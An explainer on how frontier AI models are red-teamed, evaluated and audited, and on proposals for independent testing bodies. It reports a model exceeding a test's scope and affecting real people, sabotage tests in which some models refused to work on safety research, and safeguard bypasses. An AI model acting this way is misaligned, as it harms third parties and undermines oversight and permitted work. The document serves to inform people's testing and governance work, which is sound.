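# Public and non-profit red-teaming bodies for frontier AI

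## Red teaming, evaluation and audit: what is tested and by whom

Red teaming of artificial intelligence is testing in which people or programs act as adversaries, trying to draw harmful abilities out of a model or get past the safeguards meant to block them. The name comes from military exercises and computer security, where a red team plays the enemy so that defenders can find their weak points before a real attacker does. In AI, red teaming mostly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The developer, the company that builds and releases the model, trains it on very large amounts of data instead of programming each ability, so someone has to find out afterwards what the model can do.

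A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In practice, most exercises follow four steps, according to *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a study by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues based on interviews with 26 people and observation of three public events. An organiser gathers a group of critical thinkers, gives them access to the system, asks them to draw out bad behaviour, and then analyses the results to fix the model and test later ones.

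### Four kinds of test, one model

People use "red teaming", "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, often to mean the same thing. A model that the American developer Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 has been through all three and helps show how they differ. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company offers the model under two names. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model. Mythos 5 is the same model with some of the safeguards lifted, and at launch only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers could use it.

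A capability evaluation is a structured measurement of what a model can do, usually a set of graded tasks. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran one on Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, an exercise security specialists call capture the flag. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the cyber safeguards were off. A refusal would have hidden the ability the testers wanted to measure.

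Red teaming is more open-ended. Before the launch, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a technique that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. The outside organisations Anthropic engaged had not found one either, although UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief first round.

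Those attackers targeted the classifiers, so their work was also safeguard testing, which is red teaming aimed at the refusals, filters and monitoring meant to stop misuse. Red teamers can also look for a harmful ability with no safeguard in the way. A safeguard test can simply count how many harmful requests a model complies with. One of Anthropic's partners sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences, both in plain wording and with 30 publicly known bypass techniques, and the model complied with none of them.

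An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against a standard, and the auditor may never use the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, makes a series of numbered claims about Mythos 5 and other models, including that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), all of METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of frontier models, checked one part of the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal version of the report. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also used extensive non-public data. It agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. The dispute was over whether the evidence met the standard, which was the company's own early warning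 threshold, and the review finds it plausible that the models had already crossed it.

### Misuse, loss of control and uplift

These tests address two risks, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm that a person does with the model's help, and safeguards exist mainly to prevent it. Loss of control is harm from a model that acts against the intentions of its developers and users, so there may be no malicious user to refuse. UK AISI tested Mythos 5 to measure an ability relevant to misuse, but also encountered a loss-of-control problem. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Three months before UK AISI published its account, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) had argued in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*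 that policymakers should stop treating an earlier model in the same family solely as a misuse problem.

The important measure for misuse is uplift, or how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with other available tools. An alarming answer provides no uplift if anyone could find it with a search engine. The direct way to measure uplift is to compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools, on harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous one. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes such studies as hard to design and too slow to cover every domain. Testers therefore use them to decide what level of ability should cause concern, then use faster automated tests to track whether models reach it.

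A dispute about uplift soon arose over Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities, in one case with code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government learned of this and put export controls on both versions, and Anthropic suspended them for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass worked but provided almost no uplift. Comparing Fable 5 with other models was the right way to assess uplift, though Anthropic had a strong interest in the result because two of its products were off the market at the time.

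### Elicitation and access

A test can only reveal abilities that the testers manage to bring out. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and UK AISI lists the usual methods: better prompts, adjusted settings, further training on the kind of task being tested, getting past the safeguards, and "scaffolding", which is software around the model that gives it tools or lets it try repeatedly. The institute says it is still far from being able to claim that it elicits as much as a well-motivated actor might. Testers can also overestimate a model's ability if they tune their prompts on the same tasks that they later score, so they keep the two sets of tasks separate.

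How far elicitation can go depends partly on the tester's access to the model. With black-box access, a tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs, as any customer does. Grey-box access adds some of the inner workings, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access includes all of the inner workings, including the numerical weights produced by training. Safeguards are a separate matter, and a tester may have a model with its safeguards removed but no access to its inner workings.

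### Who does the testing

Developers test their own models first. Anthropic has a Frontier Red Team for this. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an idea of the scale of such work. It describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, from that team and other sources, for signs that models had reached the internet during tests. Developers also pay outside firms. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for clients, hosts the programme through which security researchers can submit bypasses of Fable 5.

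METR appears more often than any other non-profit in 2026. Universities contribute researchers more than standing test teams, at least in the exercises described in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025). Kennedy, of the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote the paper with staff of the non-profit Humane Intelligence and others. A research institute can also do useful work without running a model. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the developer's technical documentation with earlier Anthropic documents and with those of OpenAI and Google, and examines how much of it an outsider could verify.

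The remaining testers are government bodies, two of which matter most here. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began work in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name on 14 February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has more than 100 technical staff, and tests leading models before and after release. It has no legal power to demand access to a model. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and developers can decline, as Anthropic did with a later Claude model, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

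The American body has had three names. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The body's current name adopts that term and is the title of its own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISSI is housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, but according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), its officials also report informally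 to a White House office.

CAISI leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cyber, biological and chemical risks. Its agreements with developers are voluntary too. Those it signed in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also support testing in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. CAISI cannot stop a release itself, though the export controls of June show that the US government can do so by other means.

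### What a failed attack proves

One successful attack proves that a hole exists. A failed attack proves much less, and it is possible to work out how much less.

Suppose testers make n independent attempts on a safeguard, each with the same chance p of success, and all of them fail. For large n, the highest success rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is about 3/n. This limit is the value of p at which the probability of n failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, equals 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

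A run of 300 failed attacks is still consistent with a success rate as high as 1%. At that rate, attackers who make 10,000 attempts would succeed about 100 times on average. To lower the upper limit to one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 failed attacks in a row. A safeguard that breaks once in 1,000 attempts on average would survive a test of 300 attempts about three times in four.

Even this bound is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that later attackers will try the same sort of thing. Testers' attempts tend to resemble one another. If 300 prompts are 30 variations on each of ten ideas, and the variations on each idea succeed or fail together, then n is closer to ten than 300 and the bound is about 26%. Real attackers also learn from each failure, and once one of them finds a technique that works, the next thousand attempts can copy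 it, so the old success rate no longer applies. Programs can do some of this searching too, and UK AISI has published an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Weak elicitation does the same damage, because a bound based on half-hearted attempts doesn't cover what a more determined attempt could achieve. Time pressure is greatest before a release. UK AISI may then start with automated tests that take a few days, and move on to full expert red teaming, which can take several weeks, only if the early results look worrying.

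The 1,000 hours of red teaming on Fable 5 do not give a sample size, because hours do not show how many attempts were made. Quartz (2026) reported a larger figure from Anthropic of thousands of hours of red teaming before the launch, by the US government, UK AISI and others, which also found no universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic, that finding still stood at the end of June. It did not cover narrower bypasses such as the one Amazon found, which unlocked a specific behaviour and little else. Anthropic's fix now blocks the Amazon technique in "over 99% of cases". That could still mean up to 100 failures in 10,000 tries, though the company says that what gets through is too limited to help an attacker.

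Tests for loss of control have a further difficulty, because the model itself may adapt its behaviour. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. They confirmed no instances of sabotage, but two of the models often refused to take part in the research, which makes the result harder to interpret. UK AISI also acknowledges that its method could miss sabotage by a sophisticated model that acts only when confident of success. Repeating the tests without finding sabotage would not put an upper limit on how often such a model might commit it in other situations.

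### Reassurance without rigour

Some critics suspect that red teaming mostly serves to reassure, a suspicion Michael Feffer and colleagues raise in the title of their 2024 paper, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* Kennedy and colleagues report the criticism that in-house teams are not properly blinded, have members who are too alike, and look for harms the developer has listed rather than those users would name. Singh and colleagues object that prompting a finished model is too narrow. Red teams in other fields also examine the organisation around a system, because failures often start there.

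Much of this criticism is right, and the testers concede a good part of it. UK AISI considers the science too new for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. It does claim that outsiders can check a company's statements and find weaknesses that the company can then fix.

One answer to the complaint about who takes part is to let in more people. In the autumn of 2024, Humane Intelligence and NIST ran an exercise open to any adult living in the United States. It enrolled 457 people, who tried to make three language models misbehave as a meal planner, a travel adviser and a film and television guide. This widened the range of testers, but these uses have little to do with weapons or cyberattacks, and open recruitment will seldom bring in the specialists needed to test those subjects.

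Outside testers do sometimes return unwelcome results. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's argument, from February, that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Amazon, which is also Anthropic's partner, found a bypass that took a flagship model off the market for more than two weeks and led to a new classifier. CAISSI then tested the safeguards from before and after the repair. It is hard to say this testing was just for show, although Anthropic is the only public source for CAISSI's verdict that both sets of safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

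## Proposals for public and non-profit red-teaming bodies

UK AISI and CAISSI (which older documents call CAISI) test models with developers' permission, and METR sees only what a developer agrees to show it. Since 2023, developers, think tanks and researchers have proposed firmer arrangements. The proposals differ mainly in who pays for the testing, who employs the testers, who chooses the tests and who can act on a bad result.

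The power to act matters most when time is short, so the proposals can be compared on one such case. A developer plans to release a model in a week, and an outside tester finds a reliable way past the safeguard against helping with biological weapons. Such short deadlines are common. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that outside testers rarely get more than a few weeks with a model and often get only days. If both sides agree that the flaw is serious, almost any arrangement will work, and UK AISI and CAISI have already found problems that developers fixed before release. The choice of arrangement matters more if the developer thinks the flaw is minor and wants to keep its release date.

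### Early proposals, 2023 and 2024

In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, asked for advice on how to hold AI developers to account. In response, Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* recommended that the government require outside red teaming before the release of any advanced system. A central body such as NIST could do the work, or many researchers could each get access to the model. Anthropic saw some advantages in a central body, which could coordinate experts and keep a store of intelligence about threats.

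Anthropic did not want the requirement to start at once, because nearly everyone with the necessary skills worked inside an AI company and the government would have to build up outside capacity first. Anthropic had worked with the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, since November 2022 to test whether its model could copy itself and acquire resources, and the outside evaluators still relied heavily on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic suggested that companies and auditors exchange staff, and acknowledged that this would create conflicts of interest.

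Under the 2023 proposal, the developer in the one-week case would have to halt the release and notify regulators if the model exceeded a set risk threshold and its safeguards were inadequate. But nobody had set the threshold, and Anthropic thought that doing so would take more research. In the version with many researchers, dozens of people with access might find the flaw sooner, but somebody would still have to collect their reports and judge how bad the flaw was before the week ended.

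In March 2024, Anthropic set out a more detailed scheme in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy*. Developers would first run fast, automated tests on their own models. These tests would be broad and err on the side of false alarms, so that few dangerous models passed. An alarm would lead to a slower, more thorough examination, probably by human experts. Private firms, universities and governments would all do some of the testing. The law would require only a small set of tests, and government agencies would run some of these themselves, such as those on national security.

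Anthropic wanted the mandatory set to stay small because tests that are accurate but hard to administer favour wealthy companies, while easy tests may measure nothing useful. UK AISI now works in a similar order, and with a week left it would probably not finish its expert stage. The scheme also leaves the first stage to the developer, so it depends on the developer's own tests to detect problems. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the rules because it sells access to models whose weights it keeps private. It admitted that it was "not an impartial actor" on what others should be allowed to release openly.

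The most ambitious early plan came from the Tony Blair Institute in Britain, which in 2023 proposed a national laboratory with the working name Sentinel. The state would pay for it and employ the scientists, who would design their own tests and keep some of them secret so that developers could not train future models on them. Developers would hand over code and other details of their models, voluntarily at first and perhaps later by law. Like the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British funder of high-risk research, the laboratory would operate outside many of the usual public-sector rules. Within five years it would become the "brain" of an international regulator, in a role loosely like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

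TBI suggested that developers might have to run Sentinel's tests before supplying powerful models to the governments of member countries. In the one-week case, that rule could stop a sale to a ministry but would not affect the public release.

UK AISI, which began work later that year, resembles Sentinel in its public funding and specialist staff, but it is much smaller. TBI thought it better not to fund such a laboratory than to give it too little to matter globally, and used DeepMind's budget of about £1 billion a year as a reference point. UK AISI reports £66 million a year, roughly a fifteenth of that. The comparison is a little unfair, because Sentinel was also supposed to invent new and safer kinds of AI. TBI's warning looks too strong for a body that mainly tests, since UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems on its smaller budget.

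### A permanent federal tester

Anthropic and OpenAI have both urged Congress to make CAISSI, then called CAISI, permanent in law. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, made the request in *Questions for the Record*, written answers to a House committee. Clark also wanted Congress to pay for a team with both national security and AI expertise, and for access to classified computers.

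Part of Clark's case concerned foreign models. Anthropic had put 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons to R1-0528, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which refused only four. Two Claude models refused 13 and 12, which is not very reassuring either, since each answered about half of the questions. A federal tester could check such results without sharing Anthropic's interest in how a competitor scores.

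The fullest plan for a stronger CAISSI is OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026. Taxpayers would fund the body, which would employ its own testers and borrow staff and data from national security agencies. It would have special hiring powers, like those the government used for its semiconductor programme, to recruit quickly and offer competitive pay. Once it had enough capacity, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before release. CAISSI would also certify private assessors, who would examine developers periodically between releases.

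Under this plan, CAISSI could recommend fixes but could not block a release. The developer would decide, but would have to publish the findings and explain its response. The law would also set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISSI missed it, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

In the one-week case, CAISSI reports the flaw and the developer releases the model anyway, with a public explanation. If the testers are still confirming the flaw when the deadline passes, there may be no finding to publish. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, examined the plan provision by provision in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Khan describes the arrangement as "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement" and observes that it would bind developers least when CAISSI was busiest.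 Publicity and later lawsuits may deter most harms, but they cannot undo a catastrophe. Khan suggests that a missed deadline could trigger a short extension instead of automatic permission.

OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that a federal body should lead the testing because no state can fully match its expertise, resources and access. The company also wants Congress to override state laws that regulate the same risks, which would benefit OpenAI by leaving it with one set of rules to follow. Khan warns that Congress could do this years before CAISSI is ready, removing working state laws with nothing to replace them. California's law, for example, is already in force.

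Funding may be a smaller obstacle than competing with industry for experts and setting up classified computers. According to Khan, a draft House bill implies funding of about $100 million a year, which is in the same range as UK AISI's budget. Testing a finished model is also fairly cheap compared with training one.

Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic released a competing one, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, whose proposals include government authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook for the AI age*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants qualified third parties to test models for cyber risks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. A government agency could then block or withdraw a model based on their findings, much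 as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft.

Here the agency can hold the release until the developer fixes the flaw, but it might hold back models for flaws that hardly matter. That may have happened two days after Anthropic published its plan, when the US government put export controls on Fable 5 over a bypass that, by the company's account, provided almost no uplift. An agency that can block releases therefore needs an agreed, fast way to measure how much a flaw would help an attacker. A short hold that lapses unless testers confirm the danger, similar to Khan's extension, would limit the harm from wrongly blocking a release or wrongly allowing one.

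The two developers agree on more than this dispute suggests. Anthropic also calls on its policy page for sustained investment in evaluators and well-funded teams inside NIST. Both companies would have to submit to the tests, which is some evidence that they are sincere. But they would also gain from a respected federal verdict on their products, and they could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than a start-up trying to reach the frontier.

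### Research centres under government contract

Some of the government's testers could work outside CAISSI. The United States already has federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), which non-profits or universities run under long-term government contracts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using them as independent assessors of frontier models.

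A proposal from the Federation of American Scientists responds to Executive Order 14409, which set up classified tests of models' cyber abilities. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The federation objects that no outsider can catch mistakes. It wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) to do this and names four candidates, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Government agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision.

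The centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience of working with the agencies involved, so this plan could start sooner than one that needs a new institution. Because their contracts restrict outside work, they also do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. However, their funding comes from the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency, so they may find it awkward to tell that agency it has made a mistake.

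FFRDCs would probably not catch the flaw in the one-week case, because the order concerns cyber abilities and the flaw is in a biological safeguard. If it were a cyber flaw, they might have more time. The order asks developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before a model goes to its first "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. But an additional assessor would use up some of that time, as the Federation of American Scientists concedes. Participation is also voluntary, so a developer that disagreed with the assessment could still release the model.

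### A fund that developers pay into

Developers could also pay for independent testing without choosing the testers. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The proposal was inspired by Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an inspection association after a fatal boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865. The association grew into the TÜV organisations, which now inspect products from cars to medical devices.

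Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The largest companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion when Koivula and Tlaie wrote, so each would owe about $10 million to $50 million. This is close to what a large listed company pays its financial auditors, and the contributions would grow with investment in AI.

The fund would also set minimum qualifications for assessors, approve methods and move assessors to a different company after a fixed period. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. In the one-week case, the tester could report the flaw without fear of losing the next contract, which is an improvement on a tester whom the developer pays directly. However, the developer could still release the model, because Koivula and Tlaie do not give the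 fund a say over releases.

A voluntary fund has a more basic weakness, because the developers that most need outside scrutiny have the least reason to join. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier ModelForum, an industry body, should bring the founding members together and supply the first money, which would give the largest companies strong influence over the initial rules. Koivula was a fellow at the Future of Life Institute and Tlaie at SaferAI. Both organizations are non-profits, but SaferAI develops ways to measure AI risk and could plausibly receive work from such a fund.

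### Red teaming open to the public

Kennedy and colleagues want to involve ordinary people as well as specialists. Humane Intelligence ran three pilot exercises with government partners in late 2024. One of them enrolled 457 US residents, used scenarios that NIST defined, and served as a qualifying round for the next event.

The organisers picked testers from the 30 highest scorers and brought them together from 24 to 26 October at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security. Four companies or other owners had submitted models or applications, whose abilities included generating video from text and answering questions about documents. Two teams tried to make these systems misbehave in six ways taken from a NIST list of AI risks. The testers also judged how useful the list was for guiding red teaming. The event's US government partner remains unnamed.

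The third pilot, with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, tested for cultural and linguistic bias in nine countries and languages. Open recruitment has the clearest advantage here, because a professional red team in London or San Francisco can't easily tell whether an answer would cause offence in nine countries.

Kennedy and colleagues conclude that such exercises produce meaningful results and that many other countries could run them. They give little evidence that the results are meaningful. Their paper describes the designs but includes no rates of successful attacks and no comparison with professional testers working on the same models. The most concrete result comes from Singapore, where the exercise supplied data for new automated tests and the government is following up on the gaps it revealed. Several of the authors worked for Humane Intelligence or the Singaporean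 agency, so they were assessing their own work, and they do not say who paid.

A public exercise would be little help in the one-week case. Recruiting hundreds of people takes time, and a developer is unlikely to show an unreleased model to anyone who signs up. The pilots used models already in production. Inviting the public to look for biological weapons advice would also be unwise, since successful participants would obtain it. Open exercises suit ordinary harms that vary from place to place, and they can help find talented testers, as the qualifying round did.

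### Private auditors under public oversight

Brundage and colleagues propose a market of private auditors, both for-profit and non-profit, with access to developers' confidential information. They reject the idea that government should do most of the testing. Instead, a public oversight body would set standards for the auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. They model this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created to supervise financial auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed.

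Under the proposal, auditors would choose their own methods and could widen an investigation when they found something unexpected. Red teaming would be one part of the work. Auditors would examine the whole company because an accurate test of one model can still be misleading. A developer may have a well-defended public model and a riskier one in internal use. The developer may also change a filter or give the model a new tool after the test, so the result no longer applies.

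The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. Audits at higher levels need more time and access, and rely less on the company's own claims.

| Level | Typical length | Main access | What the audit could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Outputs from several versions of a model, with some data on its reasoning; a few internal documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
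| 2, moderate | Several months | Grey-box access; models without safeguards; safety records; interviews with staff | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring or the hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Full access, with unannounced inspections and hardware checks | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

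The costs are loose estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they described METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk from its models as one of the first level 1 audits. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible.

Proponents of private auditors argue that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to keep up with new models. They also argue that a private system would avoid giving one institution too much power over AI. Khan makes a good case for government testers instead. Governments usually bring in private assessors when there are too many assessments to handle themselves, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers could also be quicker to set up, and easier to keep independent because the companies would not be paying them. Khan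 accepts that a mixture may make sense if the number of models grows.

UK AISI is evidence that a government can recruit, at least in Britain. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that its technical staff alone is at least twice the size of METR's entire workforce. CAISI has far fewer resources. Whether governments can hire enough people therefore seems to depend a good deal on whether they are willing to pay for them.

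Who would pay private auditors remains unsettled. Philanthropists and developers fund most of the work today. Brundage and colleagues discuss payment by insurers, regulators, customers or an industry levy, but don't choose between them. They would allow developers to pay for audits at the lower levels, but require funding from other sources at level 3.

In the one-week case, an auditor would report the flaw to the company's executives and board, and in some cases to a regulator. At level 2, the auditor could also check whether the company was following its own rules for releasing models. Evidence of a violation may put more pressure on the company than a disagreement about how serious the flaw is. Insurers and large customers might refuse to deal with a company that ignored the finding. But the auditor could not stop the release unless the law required a successful audit first. If the developer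 made a last-minute repair, the auditor would need to test the model again, because the earlier result would no longer apply.

Many of this proposal's 45 or so authors would benefit from it, because more auditing would mean more work for their employers. They include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already evaluate AI models, and of UL Solutions, a commercial product-testing company. Other authors are academics or work at policy institutes, and not every author endorses every claim.

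Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised non-profits and government institutes that evaluate frontier AI for safety together have only a few hundred full-time employees. METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Brundage and colleagues think the existing organisations could probably cover all frontier developers at the lower levels if they drew on outside talent, but could not immediately meet universal demand at the highest. They suggest accrediting auditors by speciality and training academics, including graduate students, to do some of the work.

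A permanent CAISSI, an industry fund and a private market would all have to recruit from this small group, in competition with the developers. Finding enough qualified people for the audits would be harder than paying for them. The smallest contribution to the fund that Koivula and Tlaie describe is about $10 million from one company, which would pay for 16 to 33 level 1 audits at the prices in the table.

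## Independence from developers and from governments

Several of these proposals would use developers' money to pay the people who test their models. A tester paid this way can sometimes stay independent, and one who takes no money from developers may still depend on them in other ways. Four questions help to assess a tester's independence: who pays for the work, who selects the tester, who directs the testing, and who may publish the results. The same questions apply to a government body's independence from ministers and officials.

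*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation in similar terms. Evaluators must be able to use their own judgement about methods and results, and report what they find, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies computers, data and model access. They must also be able to repeat their tests and keep working over time.

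A tester can be free of pressure from developers and still depend on others to run its tests. In a joint exercise on AI agents in 2025, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and was credited as a co-author. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. No developer had pressured the Kenyan staff, but it is unclear whether they could have repeated the evaluation without help. In twelve African projects that Adan and colleagues examined, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the infrastructure were at most partly independent. This result follows partly from the definition of independence, which requires the ability to run and repeat tests.

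### Why a hired assessor may be lenient

The case for outside testers starts from developers' conflict of interest. A developer earns money by releasing a model and loses money by delaying, so it has a reason to interpret ambiguous test results favourably. Hiring an outside assessor does not remove the conflict if the developer picks and pays the assessor, because the assessor wants repeat work and the developer is more likely to rehire someone whose reports make release easier. Over time, reports will tend to favour the client, even if nobody lies outright.

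Developers generally gain from releasing a model, but a release with a serious flaw can hurt the developer, as Anthropic found when it suspended Fable 5 for more than two weeks. Developers therefore have good reason to want an honest search for flaws before launch. Their interests differ from the public's when most of the harm from a flaw would fall on other people, or when the flaw would probably never be discovered.

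An assessor may also lose business by being lenient. Customers and regulators put more trust in strict assessors, so clients benefit from hiring one with a reputation for strictness. But this only works if outsiders can tell which assessors are strict. That will be hard in AI, because a clean report can mean either a safe model or a weak test.

Credit ratings illustrate the risk of companies paying their own evaluators. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) note in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that before the 2008 crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could go to another agency if one did not give them the top rating. Strobl and Xia provide more direct evidence that money changes ratings. They compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors.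 The gap between the ratings was wider where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best test of a remedy comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, and most hired and paid a private firm to do it. The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

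These safeguards did not work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper one would have cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers chose about half of them at random and changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
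- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the study, the researchers also repeated readings at some of these plants without warning the auditors, so they could compare how honestly auditors reported under the two systems.

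Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates (fine solids such as soot), but repeat readings showed that 59% of plants exceeded it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Plants under the new system also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants.

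Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. This rules out the explanation that the new system simply attracted more honest firms. Some cheating continued under the new system, where 39% of auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each change contributed, because they introduced the first three together. But reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the pay helped. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Random assignment does little good, for example, if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

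The lesson about incentives probably carries over to AI. If the same firm is honest under one contract and dishonest under another, checking auditors' qualifications is not enough. But a regulator could not copy the Gujarat design directly, because 42 audit firms took part in its first year and AI has only a handful of specialised evaluators. Random assignment among three or four organisations, some with close ties to a particular developer, would be much less random.

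Repeat tests are a weaker check on AI auditors than on pollution auditors. Two teams that sample the same chimney ten days apart should get similar results, but if a second red team finds a jailbreak that the first one missed, the first team may have been lenient, unlucky or less skilled. AI auditors also have less need to invent numbers, because they can agree to a narrow scope or word their findings gently, and a repeat test would not catch either.

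The fall in pollution is the result least likely to carry over to frontier AI, because CAISSI and UK AISI have no power over developers comparable to that of Gujarat's regulator over polluters. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had the water or electricity cut off at roughly one in ten of the plants, so a truthful report could lead to a severe penalty.

### What an adverse report costs

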